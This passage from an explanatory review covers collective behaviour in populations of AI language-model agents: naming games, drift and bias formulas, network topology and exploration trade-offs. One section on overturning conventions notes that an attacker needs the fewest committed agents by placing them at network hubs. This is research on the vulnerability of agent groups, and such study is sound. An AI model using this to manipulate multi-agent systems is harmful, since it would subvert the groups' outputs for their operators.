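In the strict sense, nobody has demonstrated a phase transition in a group of AI agents. If agents follow the tanh curve, and β and h stay the same as the group grows, a transition follows mathematically. But experiments use finite groups, in which the change is gradual, and the majority force of several 2024 models fell as groups grew. El and colleagues therefore describe the critical temperature they calculated for groups of 32 as a finite-size analogue of a transition. They found it by adding an adjustable noise level to their fitted formula and simulating the groups, without changing the agents' sampling temperature.

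The comparison is still useful for calculation. An experimenter who has measured how single agents respond to a majority can use the Curie–Weiss equations to calculate the lock-in boundary and the number of committed agents needed to cross it. Both predictions agreed with experiments on whole groups. However, β and h can't be derived from the equations and have to be measured again for each model, question and prompt.

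Related formulas also work outside fully visible groups, though less precisely. El and colleagues fitted their formula to one set of questions and used it to predict votes on others. In groups of 64 that combined GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the formula scored 80% to 82% when predicting the next round, but 67% to 70% when predicting the whole discussion from the starting votes. It was better at estimating how often each type of outcome occurred, with an average error of about three to five percentage points in the original groups.

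A theory can also fail because agents don't do what it assumes. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many peers each agent must be able to reach for a group of 40 to eliminate wrong hypotheses faster than new ones appear. For a task based on finding faults in aircraft collision-avoidance software, the theory predicted 10.9 connections. Simple rule-based programs closely matched this prediction. Agents running on GPT-6 Luna needed about 10 connections when every test result was shared automatically, and about 14 when they could choose what to report. For agents running on Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 13 and 29.

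Agents often left out negative results, which would have let others discard a wrong hypothesis. Setting GPT-6 Luna to reason for longer usually raised the number of connections needed, because the agents all chose the same promising tests. The theory assumes they choose tests independently and at random.

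## When agreement is a matter of chance

If agents follow the majority strongly enough, their group won't stay evenly split, but the majority rule doesn't determine which option wins. When no agent has a preference, the winner depends on which answers happen to come up first. A slight preference can also decide the outcome, and a single run looks the same whether the cause was chance or preference. Researchers have studied the difference between the two mainly with naming games.

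### The naming game

In the classic game, designed for simple programs, each agent keeps a list of words for the same object. All the lists start empty, and each encounter has three steps:

1. The experimenter picks a speaker and a listener at random.
2. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it to its list.

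The lists first fill with competing words, then begin to overlap, until one word quickly takes over. No agent sees the whole group or tries to make it agree.

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) adapted the game for groups of 24 AI agents. In each encounter, two agents simultaneously chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters and described a game between two players, without mentioning a group.

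Groups of agents running on Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on one letter within about 15 rounds, where a round has as many encounters as the group has members. Llama 2 70B took longer. Groups of 200 agents needed about as many rounds as groups of 24. All four models date from 2023 or 2024.

One objection is that the agents may have been reproducing published results on such games from their training data. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) gave 14 models the game's rules and asked what the game resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice.

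Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked models whether they were facing one player or a population, and every answer was one player. They argue that if each pair had kept its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would have struggled to agree. Prior knowledge may well explain why the agents tried to match each other, but it can't explain why one arbitrary letter won more often than another.

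### A preference that appears only through interaction

When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on "A", which individual agents overwhelmingly preferred. But groups favoured certain letters even when agents showed no preference in their first choice.

Ashery and colleagues traced this effect in Llama 3.1 70B, with agents choosing between the letters Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, the agents picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from half. After one encounter, they usually repeated a successful letter and switched after a failure, and their choices remained balanced overall.

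The imbalance appeared in the third encounter. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, the agent chose Q only 45% of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would have chosen it 85% of the time. Across the most likely histories, the chance of choosing M was now 56%. Agents therefore met M more often, which gave them more successes with it and more reason to repeat it. Testing a model with an empty memory can't reveal this kind of preference.

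The favoured letter was also harder to replace. After a group had agreed on a letter, the researchers added committed agents that always played the other one. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the agreement ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups that started in agreement on the less favoured letter abandoned it even without committed agents.

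### How a sample breaks a tie

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, isolates the role of chance in a simple mathematical model. Each agent holds a probability distribution over K labels, such as 50% for A and 50% for B. In each exchange, a random speaker draws a label from its distribution, and a random listener moves part of the way toward that label:

x_L′ = (1 − α)x_L + αy.

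Here x_L and x_L′ are the listener's distributions before and after the exchange. The message y puts 100% on the label the speaker drew. The step size α is between 0 and 1, and a listener with α = 1 copies the message outright.

Suppose all 24 agents in a group are at 50–50 and α is 0.5. If speakers sent their full distributions, each listener would average 50% with 50%, and the tie would last forever. If the first speaker sends the label A instead, the listener moves to 75% for A, and the group's average rises to about 51%. When that listener later speaks, it will probably say A, which will move another agent the same way.

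These agents repeat labels in proportion to their current probabilities, which neither favours the leading label nor pulls the group back to a tie. The expected lead after the next exchange therefore equals the current lead. This corresponds to a majority force of exactly 1, the threshold between disorder and order. The group's average changes at random and settles only when every agent is certain of the same label.

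Tanaka calls this memetic drift, by analogy with genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no advantage can spread through a population by luck. When α is 1, a label's chance of winning equals its average share at the start, so with three equally popular labels, each wins a third of the time.

### How long agreement takes

Tanaka measures progress by squaring each label's average share in the group and adding up the squares. The result, U, is 1/K at a perfect tie and 1 when every agent is certain of the same label. Tanaka calls U "polarization", but "alignment" is a clearer name because U is highest when everyone agrees.

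One exchange changes the group's average by α/N times the gap between the message and the listener's distribution, where N is the number of agents. The gap is equally likely to favour any label, so the changes cancel out on average, but their squares don't. From a perfect tie, the expected rise in U is

(α²/mN²) × (1 − 1/K).

In this formula and those below, m is the number of samples in each message, not the collective opinion. A message with more samples represents the speaker's distribution with less noise. As m grows, the message approaches the full distribution and the rise approaches zero.

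The rise also becomes smaller as agents become more certain, because their samples vary less. If all agents have nearly the same distribution, the expected rise at any point is (α²/mN²) × (1 − U). Adding up these rises gives the number of exchanges needed to reach a chosen level of alignment, U\*:

t ≈ (mN²/α²) × log[(1 − 1/K)/(1 − U\*)].

With 24 agents, three labels, one sample per message and an α of 0.5, the group needs about 4,400 exchanges, or about 180 per agent, to reach an alignment of 0.9. At that alignment, the leading label has an average share of about 95% if the other two split the rest. The total comes from multiplying 24²/0.25 = 2,304 by the natural logarithm of 0.667/0.1, which is 1.90. Doubling the group would quadruple the total.

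The estimate is rough. Tanaka notes that the formula overestimates the time when α is large. The paper's fuller equations, which allow for differences between agents, give about 3,300 exchanges for this example. Individual runs can be much longer or shorter.

Tanaka tested the formula on groups of N = 2 to 32 agents running on GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents chose among three made-up labels, remembered the last ten they had heard, and received no reward for agreeing. The early rise in alignment was roughly proportional to 1/N², and the time to agreement was roughly proportional to N². In a separate test with four GPT-4o agents, sending more labels per message slowed the early rise about as much as predicted.

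The timing results are the weaker evidence, because each group size had only five runs per model. Runs also stopped after 30N exchanges, and the averages left out groups that hadn't agreed by then. In a group of 32, even agents that copied every label would typically need about that many exchanges, so the averages probably exclude many slow runs.

Drift alone also can't explain the speed of the letter game. Under drift, agreement would take about N² exchanges, so the number of rounds should grow in proportion to group size, yet groups of 200 needed about as many rounds as groups of 24. The agents earned points for matching and nearly always repeated a successful letter, so any lead tended to grow. Chance could still have decided which letter got ahead first.

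### When a slight preference beats chance

Tanaka adds a preference by multiplying the odds that a speaker chooses one label by eʰ. Because h measures a change in odds, it isn't comparable with the built-in bias in the majority rule. With an h of 0.02, an undecided agent chooses the favoured label 50.5% of the time, which is too close to a coin toss to detect with a few hundred test questions.

In a group, this tiny advantage applies in every exchange. For two labels that start level, the favoured one wins with a probability of about

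1/(1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = mNh/α.

Chance dominates when Γ is well below 1, and the preference dominates when Γ is well above 1. The change happens at around α/(mh) agents, which is 25 agents when h = 0.02, α = 0.5 and there is one sample per message (m = 1).

| Agents | Γ | Chance that the favoured label wins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.32 | 58% |
| 24 | 0.96 | 72% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |
| 800 | 32 | almost 100% |

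A larger group or a longer message makes each random step smaller compared with the steady push of the preference. A larger α has the opposite effect, because the noise grows faster with α than the preference does.

Tanaka found the same pattern when GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run in groups of 8, but "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800. A weak preference for "Cat" was enough to produce that consistency, so it doesn't show that the agents had a good reason for their choice.

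This is consistent with the finding by De Marzo and colleagues that a group can stay locked into an option its agents disfavour. Their locked-in groups started with a large majority for that option, whereas Tanaka's started evenly split. Chance affects large groups less in both cases, so they are more likely than small groups to settle on a weakly preferred option after an even split, and less likely to move away from an established majority.

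### Group size and the direction of bias

In Tanaka's model, a larger group can only strengthen a preference that agents already have. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* reports a wider range of effects. Ariel Flint, who also led the letter experiment, and colleagues used the same game with 11 pairs of socially meaningful words and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B.

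With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 histories. The researchers recorded each model's probabilities for every history, then simulated the game without running the model again. The simulations closely matched games with real agents and allowed the researchers to study groups of up to a million, according to Quadir's statement from City St George's, University of London.

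Interaction could strengthen a preference, create one or reverse it. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Individual agents had almost the same preferences between "her" and "his" in all four models, yet groups running on Phi-4 or QwQ-32B converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his". A reversal is possible because an agent's first choice shows only how it behaves with no history, while the group's result also depends on how agents respond to mixed histories, as with Q and M.

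As groups grew, the same word won more often. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and effectively all with 1,000. The group size at which the winner became certain ranged from 2 agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White".

Chance mattered more in large groups than Tanaka's formula predicts. If groups of 10 agents choose the favoured word 72% of the time, the formula predicts that groups of 100 will choose it 99.99% of the time, but the observed figure was 98.1%. This is probably because agents in this game reinforce a lead, so an early accident can settle the outcome before a slight preference has time to add up.

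Larger groups didn't always reach agreement. Large Llama groups choosing between "less" and "more" stayed mixed because near-agreement on either word was unstable. When agents gave short reasons for their choices, larger groups still became more predictable. Each group consisted of copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) extends the game to agents that can meet only their neighbours in a network.

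### Sampling temperature and three kinds of listener

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (August 2026), by Cristiano De Nobili and colleagues, shows that the effect of sampling temperature on the speed of agreement depends on the model. They returned to the classic game with word lists, but let a language model make the listener's decision. If it answered "yes" to the speaker's word, both agents deleted all their other words. If it answered "no", the listener added the word unless it was already on the list.

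The model could make two kinds of mistake: rejecting a word that was on its list, or accepting one that wasn't. The researchers measured the chance of a "yes" in each situation, calling it π for words on the list and φ for words not on it. The classic game has a π of 1 and a φ of 0. At temperatures from 0.05 to 2.0, three small models behaved quite differently:

| Listener | Word on the list (π) | Word not on the list (φ) | Effect of a higher temperature |
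|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, permissive | fell from about 1.0 to 0.55 | up to 0.5 early on | agreement took about four times as long |
| Mistral 7B, nearly deterministic | about 1.0 | close to 0 after a brief rise | almost none |
| Phi-3 14B, conservative | fell from about 0.75 to 0.30 | close to 0 | agreement came sooner in groups of 150 |

Most surprisingly, Phi-3's agents accumulated an average of up to 34 words each at the lowest temperature, which made it hard for any one word to take over. At the highest temperature, their word lists stayed short. A trend fitted across groups of 50 to 150 agents runs in the opposite direction, but its margin of error is very wide.

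The researchers report that all three models reached agreement at every temperature. However, some runs were unfinished when the simulation ended, especially those with Phi-3 at low temperatures. In theory, when two words compete in a very large group, a lead grows only if

3π − 2φ − 1 > 0.

If listeners never accept unfamiliar words, groups should agree only if π is above one third. At the highest temperature, Phi-3's π was just below one third, but its groups still agreed, which is possible because the boundary is sharp only in very large groups.

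The three types may partly reflect the prompt, which asked "Do we add w to the list?", where w is the proposed word. If the word is already on the list, "no" is a sensible reply, but the game counted it as a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that a different wording could change both rates, but they didn't test one.

### Why one unanimous run is weak evidence

Drift always ends in agreement if it continues long enough, so a unanimous group may have chosen its answer by chance. Neither a long discussion nor the agents' confidence at the end can rule this out, because drift would produce both.

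Rerunning the group from the same starting point is a better test. If two options are equally likely to win by chance, five runs will all end on the same one about 6% of the time, and ten runs about 0.2%. El and colleagues ran each of their set-ups four times, and four runs would all match by chance 12.5% of the time.

If the reruns settle on different options, chance had a large part in the outcome. If they all settle on the same one, the cause is systematic, but it may be only a preference for a word. Swapping or renaming the labels without changing the content of the options can expose such a preference. Changing the group size also helps, because a result that holds with 800 agents but not with 8 may come from a very weak preference.

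A result that passes these checks may still be wrong, because copies of a model can share a false belief as easily as a preference for "Cat". The naming games had no correct answer. Researchers can test whether a group has combined real information only when its agents have some, as in the Flag Game, where each agent sees a different piece of the evidence.

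## How connection patterns change the speed and outcome of agreement

In the naming games described so far, any agent could meet any other. In practice, an agent may exchange messages with only a few others. Limited contact can slow agreement, change which word the agents settle on, and make an established word easier to replace, even when no word is better than another.

Most of the research uses four topologies:

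- In a ring, each agent can meet only its nearest neighbours. If six agents, A to F, sit in a circle, A can meet B and F, and a word that starts with A needs three steps to reach D.
- In a complete network, every agent can meet every other, so six agents have 15 connections. Researchers also call such a group fully mixed.
- In a random regular network, all agents have the same number of connections, but chance decides who their partners are. If 10,000 agents have four partners each, most pairs are fewer than ten steps apart, whereas agents on opposite sides of a ring that size are 5,000 steps apart.
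- In a network with hubs, a few agents have far more connections than the rest. The extreme case is a star, such as one agent with ten partners who can meet nobody else.

### Local agreement gets in the way

On a ring, neighbours meet repeatedly, so they soon agree on a word. But different parts of the ring settle on different words, which divides the group into many small domains. After that, neighbours disagree only at the borders between domains.

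*Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games*, by Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues, analyzes how the borders between domains move in the classic naming game. Neither side of a border has an advantage, so the border wanders at random. When two borders meet, the domain between them disappears. For one word to take over a ring of N agents, borders must wander a distance comparable to N, which takes about N² random moves. Each border moves only about once in every N encounters, because the encounters are spread around the whole ring. Agreement therefore takes a number of encounters proportional to N³, compared with N¹·⁵ in a complete network. Doubling the group multiplies the total by 8 on a ring and by about 2.8 in a complete network.

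Some sparse networks reach agreement faster than this. In Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues' *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks*, the number of encounters needed for agreement grew as about N¹·⁴ on random networks and networks with hubs, even when agents averaged only four connections. Words could cross the group in a few steps, so agreement didn't depend on borders drifting. Agreement was faster with more connections and slower with more clustering, in which an agent's neighbours are also connected to one another. Some networks made up of separate communities kept several words for a long time.

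People also get stuck in local agreement. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, paid groups of 24 or 48 people to match a partner's name for a pictured face. Every fully mixed group, in which anyone could be paired with anyone, agreed on one name. When each player had only four possible partners, on a ring or a random network, no group agreed on one name, and the most popular name reached only a third of the players on average. Yet some players on rings were matching half the time by the fourth round, well ahead of the fully mixed groups. The games lasted only about 30 rounds, so the divided groups might have agreed with more time.

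### Four models on larger networks

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, by Roberto Passaro and colleagues (October 2026), makes a similar comparison for AI agents. The researchers simulated groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents using the response probabilities that Flint and colleagues had recorded for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. They also used the same game, with 11 word pairs and a memory of five encounters.

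The researchers compared a complete network, a random regular network with four connections per agent, and two networks in which some agents had more connections than others. One of these two had pronounced hubs. Its 10,000 agents averaged 8.6 connections, but half had four or five, and the best-connected 2.5% had between 36 and 100. The other was more even, with an average of 4.8. The researchers ran most conditions 1,000 times and counted a group as agreeing once more than 98% of its recent encounters were matches.

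For GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, agreement was fastest on the complete network, followed by the network with hubs, the more even network and the random regular network. The delay depended on the word pair. With QwQ-32B in groups of 10,000, the random regular network was 1.3 times slower than the complete one for "Mexican" and "American", but 12.2 times slower for "she" and "he". Giving each agent 16 partners instead of four removed most of the delay, leaving no word pair more than 1.8 times slower. For three of Llama's word pairs, the order of the networks was reversed.

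The network's topology rarely changed which word won. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, all the groups reached agreement on every network, and in 40 of these the same word won most runs on all of them. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. On the complete network, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with larger groups. On the random regular network, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all of them with 100,000. The result for "tall" and "short" reversed in a similar way. Chance can't explain these reversals, because they became more consistent as groups grew.

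The cause must be repeated meetings with the same partners. An agent on a random regular network has as many encounters as one on a complete network, and in these simulations it responds to each history in the same way. The only difference is that it keeps meeting the same four agents, whose memories come to resemble its own. This changes the mix of histories it goes through, which can decide the winner, as it did with Q and M.

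### When fewer connections allow agreement

Flint and colleagues found that large, fully mixed Llama groups can't settle on "young" or "old". But on the random regular network and the more even of the two unequal networks, Llama groups of every size agreed in every run. On the network with hubs, they agreed in only 7% of runs with 1,000 agents and in none with more. For "more" and "less", the other pair on which fully mixed groups failed, Llama groups agreed only on the random regular network, in 10% of runs with 1,000 agents.

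To find out why sparse connections helped, Passaro and colleagues ran a control that kept each agent's number of connections the same but reshuffled all the partners before every encounter. Groups choosing between "young" and "old" then did not agree in any run. Groups choosing between "African" and "White", which had agreed on all the original networks, still did, so reshuffling doesn't always prevent agreement. Sparse connections therefore help only if agents keep the same neighbours.

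On a complete network, 100 Llama agents needed an average of 187 rounds to agree on "young" or "old", and 200 agents needed 2,160. With four fixed partners each, 200 agents needed only 51 rounds. A likely reason is that small groups can agree by chance where large ones can't. Each neighbourhood may act as a small group that settles on a word and then keeps its members' memories full of matches, and agreement can then spread from there.

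The same local agreements slow the group down when it would have agreed anyway. Across the 42 combinations that always reached agreement, reshuffling the partners shortened the typical time to agreement by 14%, and by 45% in the ten slowest cases.

### Overturning an established word

Passaro and colleagues also measured how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention. They started groups of 10,000 agents in full agreement on one word, with memories consistent with that agreement, and committed some of the agents to the other word. They defined the critical share as the smallest share of committed agents that converted the group in at least half of 200 runs.

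On the network with hubs, the median critical share was about 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. In a group of 10,000, that is roughly 260, 1,600 and 3,500 agents. Apart from ties, this order held for every model, word pair and direction of change.

Hubs have this leverage mainly because they take part in more encounters. The simulation picks a connection at random, and the two agents it links then meet, so an agent with 55 connections has more than 12 times as many encounters as one with 4.4. The best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 connections each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they fill 16% of the places in all encounters (2.5% × 55/8.6). The same calculation gives nearly the same result for all three placements.

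| Position of the committed agents | Median critical share of agents | Their share of places in encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | about 16% |
| Random | 16.0% | about 16% |
| Fewest connections | 34.9% | about 17% |

An attacker who wants to change a convention therefore needs committed agents in about one in six of the places in encounters, and using hubs reaches that share with the fewest agents. Committed hubs also stop spreading the old word. A separate measurement supports this account. When groups were first forming a convention, hubs reached a high rate of matches somewhat earlier than other agents, and they kept this lead when the researchers reshuffled everyone's partners. The lead came from having more encounters, and depended little on who the hubs' neighbours were.

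A central agent also has extra weight when agents average opinions. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) gives the formula for a star. If the hub gives its own opinion a weight of α_c at each step, and each outer agent gives its own a weight of α_l, the hub's first opinion has a weight of

(1 − α_l) / (2 − α_l − α_c)

in the final consensus. If all agents give themselves a weight of 0.5, this is one half, whether there are ten outer agents or a thousand. If the hub is more stubborn and gives itself 0.8, its weight rises to 71%.

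The medians in the table don't show how widely results varied between models and words. For some word pairs, Llama groups abandoned the established word without any committed agents, while a few QwQ-32B conventions survived until 99% of the group were randomly placed agents committed to the alternative.

Whether a group is easier to overturn on a network with fewer connections than on a complete network also depends on the model. With random placement, overturning the word that Phi-4 groups preferred took 29% of the agents on a complete network and 13% on a random regular one. The share also fell for GPT-4o, from 17% to 12%, but rose for Llama, from 24% to 31%. For the classic naming game, Zhang, Lim and Szymanski (2013) calculated in *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks* that the critical share falls, as it did for Phi-4 and GPT-4o, from about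 10% on a complete network to about 5% when agents have four connections on average. A safety test on a complete network can therefore overstate or understate how well a group with fewer connections would resist.

### Memory and clustering in small groups

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran live agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of using recorded probabilities. Agents in groups of 16 chose among ten letters and remembered their last two, five or ten encounters. Each agent had three partners, in one of eight network arrangements. Four of these networks had short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four had tighter clusters with longer paths between them. The researchers call these four "centralized", although they had no hubs.

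The clustered networks and a longer memory both kept more letters in use. Memory had opposite effects on how soon a group settled. A group had settled when its number of letters stayed close to the final level, even if that level was more than one.

| Encounters remembered | Settling time, short paths | Settling time, clustered | Final matches, short paths | Final matches, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
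| 2 | 419 | 926 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 482 | 284 | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 615 | 190 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

Settling times are measured in single encounters. Clustered groups of agents with a long memory settled quickly because each cluster kept its own letter. The agents mostly chose the letter their recent partners had used most often, so an agent that remembered ten encounters within its cluster would ignore one outsider with a different letter, while an agent that remembered only two could easily switch. Agents that linked different parts of the network matched their partners less often than others did, and a long memory made this worse.

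An operator who checks only how often pairs of agents match can therefore miss a lasting division. In the clustered groups with long memories, pairs matched about nine times in ten, although several letters remained in use. Separate clusters with their own letters are closer to polarization than to fragmentation, the term Mehdizadeh and Hilbert use.

Passaro and colleagues' groups were much more likely to agree, probably because their networks had random connections and hardly any clustering. Their agents also had only two words to choose from, and their runs could last 100,000 rounds. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert stopped their runs after 1,600 encounters, about 200 per agent, so some of the divisions they found might have disappeared later. Their measure also counts any letter that appeared even once in the last 50 encounters.

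### Live agents and stronger opinions

The large simulations used four models from 2024 and early 2025. Agents that choose between two words and remember five encounters are also much simpler than those in use now. With more than two words to choose from, a group can move from one convention to another through a third, which may change the critical share.

The simulations assume that an agent responds the same way however many connections it has. This is reasonable for a game whose prompt never mentions the number of partners, but it can fail when agents know that number. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told agents running on Mistral 7B how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post. Agents that followed 20 accounts usually shared the post once about 30% of those accounts had, while agents that followed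 152 needed only about 10%.

This difference changed the predictions for whole networks. When Baumann and Starnini gave all agents the same average response, they predicted that a post would spread through a network with hubs from almost any starting point. When they used responses measured separately for each number of contacts, they predicted that the post would need to start with 4% to 13% of the agents, which matched the live groups.

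Live agents can also plan how to agree. In Grötschla, Müller and colleagues' *AgentsNet* (2025), networks of 4 to 16 agents had to agree on 0 or 1 by messaging their neighbours, with enough rounds for information to cross the network and return. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, and Llama 4 Scout succeeded 67% of the time. Sparse connections hinder agreement less when agents know that the whole group must agree and can pass on what they have heard.

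Connection patterns may also matter less when a model already leans strongly toward one answer. In Dhayalkar's simulations, 10,000 agents based on small models revised their estimates of how likely a claim was to be true. The connection pattern explained almost none of the variation in their final average estimate, which depended mostly on the model and the wording of the messages. Having up to 10% of the agents committed to a fixed view moved the average by at most 15 percentage points, but often prevented agreement.

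Dhayalkar concludes that committed agents fragment a group instead of winning it over. Some of this apparent fragmentation may come from the measure of agreement, which required the standard deviation of all answers to be below 12 points. If 10% of agents always say 95% and the other 90% all say 50%, the standard deviation is 13.5 points, even though the ordinary agents agree perfectly. The committed share was also below the 16% that Passaro and colleagues typically needed with random placement, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

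## Sharing information against keeping alternatives open

Settling quickly does no harm in a naming game, where any word is as good as another, but when some answers are better than others, a group that settles quickly may settle on a poor one. Agents then have to divide their effort between exploring (trying options of unknown value) and exploiting (using the best option found so far). In a dense network, a good option reaches all the agents sooner, but they stop exploring once they have all adopted it.

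Researchers first studied this trade-off in simulated learners and in people. Most of the tests with AI agents date from 2026, and they reproduce only some of the earlier results.

### Searching a rugged landscape

*The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) simulated 100 agents working on the same problem. Each solution was a string of 20 digits, all zeros or ones, so there were about a million possible solutions, each with a score. A digit's effect on the score depended on several other digits, so a change that improved one solution could make another worse. Researchers call this a rugged landscape because it has many hills of different heights, and at the top of any hill, every small change to the solution lowers the score.

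In each round, an agent followed a simple rule:

1. It compared its score with the scores of the agents it was connected to.
2. If any of them had a higher score, it copied the best solution it could see.
3. If none did, it changed one of its own digits at random and kept the change if its score rose.

In a complete network, all the agents copy the best starting solution in the first round. They then climb the same hill and stop at its top, even if there is a higher one elsewhere. On a line, a solution spreads only one position per round, so distant agents keep climbing their own hills, one of which may be higher. Networks with short paths between agents, which Lazer and Friedman call efficient, therefore did better in the early rounds but worse in the long run. If the landscape has only one hill, slow networks have no long-run advantage, because every climb ends at the same place.

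### Losing the better option to early bad luck

Zollman found a similar effect in simulated scientific communities in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). The scientists choose between two methods, use whichever seems better, and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. The group can settle on the worse method even when every scientist draws sensible conclusions from the evidence they have, because a method produces new evidence only while someone is using it.

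Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients, which everyone knows, and a new one cures 60%, which nobody knows yet. Four researchers each start as if they had already seen the new treatment cure three of five patients, so they estimate its cure rate at 60%. Each tries it on five more patients and gives it up if the updated estimate falls below 50%. They cure 1, 1, 3 and 4 patients, a total of 9 out of 20, when the expected number is 12.

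If all four know all the results, their shared estimate is (3 + 9)/(5 + 20) = 48%. They all go back to the old treatment, no further evidence arrives, and they never learn that the new one is better. If the researchers form a line and know only their own and their neighbours' results, two of them carry on:

| Researcher | Patients cured | Estimate after seeing neighbours' results | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
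| 1 | 1 of 5 | 5/15 = 33% | gives up |
| 2 | 1 of 5 | 8/20 = 40% | gives up |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 11/20 = 55% | continues |
| 4 | 4 of 5 | 10/15 = 67% | continues |

If researcher 3 then cures three of every five patients, researcher 2's estimate rises above 50% after five more rounds, and researcher 2 tries the new treatment again.

With these numbers, the fully connected group gives up after the first round about 13% of the time. Four researchers who never share results each have a 9% chance of giving up at that point, but all four would almost never give up together. However, an isolated researcher who gives up never hears of the others' success.

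In Zollman's simulations, scientists in complete networks settled on a method fastest, while those in rings took longer but more often settled on the better one. Strong initial beliefs could also keep both methods in use. But combining strong beliefs with sparse connections was harmful because the scientists took too long to abandon the worse method.

Zollman's example is the search for the cause of peptic ulcers, which *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) also uses. Doctors had long disagreed about whether excess acid or bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on them nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published decisive evidence that bacteria were responsible. The case fits the model, but it can't show that doctors would have found the answer sooner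 if they had communicated less.

### When sparse networks lose their advantage

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with a wider range of parameter values. Sparse networks did better only when learning was especially difficult, with few scientists, little data per round and two methods of nearly equal quality. The same pattern holds for the four researchers in the example. If each treats 50 patients per round instead of five, the fully connected group's chance of giving up after the first round falls from 13% to about 0.2%. If each still treats five but the new treatment cures 80% of patients instead of 60%, the chance is below 0.1%. In both cases, a dense network learns faster at almost no risk.

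*Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds* (2026) reports that free exchange of information can also make a group's beliefs less accurate, even when its members are idealized reasoners who follow the rules of probability.

*Collaborative Learning in Networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) tested Lazer and Friedman's prediction on people. Groups of 16 searched a hidden landscape for 15 rounds. In each round, players chose a point on a map, received its payoff, and saw the choices and payoffs of three others. The researchers used eight networks that differed in average path length, the number of steps between a typical pair of players. Groups with shorter paths earned more, even on complex landscapes. Mason and Watts attributed the difference from Lazer and Friedman's simulation to players copying one another only partly and imprecisely, which preserved some variety.

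Connections can also increase one kind of exploration while reducing another. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave groups of 16 people a complex problem to solve. People in tightly clustered networks gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories.

### Partial and intermittent contact

Limiting contact within a group can preserve alternatives while still letting members combine them. In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had people develop virtual remedies by combining ingredients. In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was most successful, and variety fell sharply. Partially connected groups kept more variety and combined different solutions into complex remedies that fully connected groups never produced. Some program-search systems apply the same principle by keeping candidate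 programs on separate "islands" that exchange material only occasionally.

Another possibility is to limit when people communicate. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence*, asked groups of three people to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Groups in constant contact found good routes on average but found the best one less often than people working alone. Groups with intermittent contact found the best route about as often as people working alone, and their average was about as good as that of groups in constant contact.

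Intermittent contact may help AI agents too, but the evidence is indirect. Breaks in contact restored the independence of Liu's GPT-4o agents. However, those agents were giving opinions about stereotypes, which had no score, so the experiment couldn't show whether breaks improve performance.

### AI agents on the same eight networks

The closest AI version of a human experiment uses Mason and Watts's task. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) placed 16 gpt-oss-120b agents on the same eight networks. The agents searched a 101-by-101 grid with payoffs from 0 to 100, and played 480 games on 60 new landscapes.

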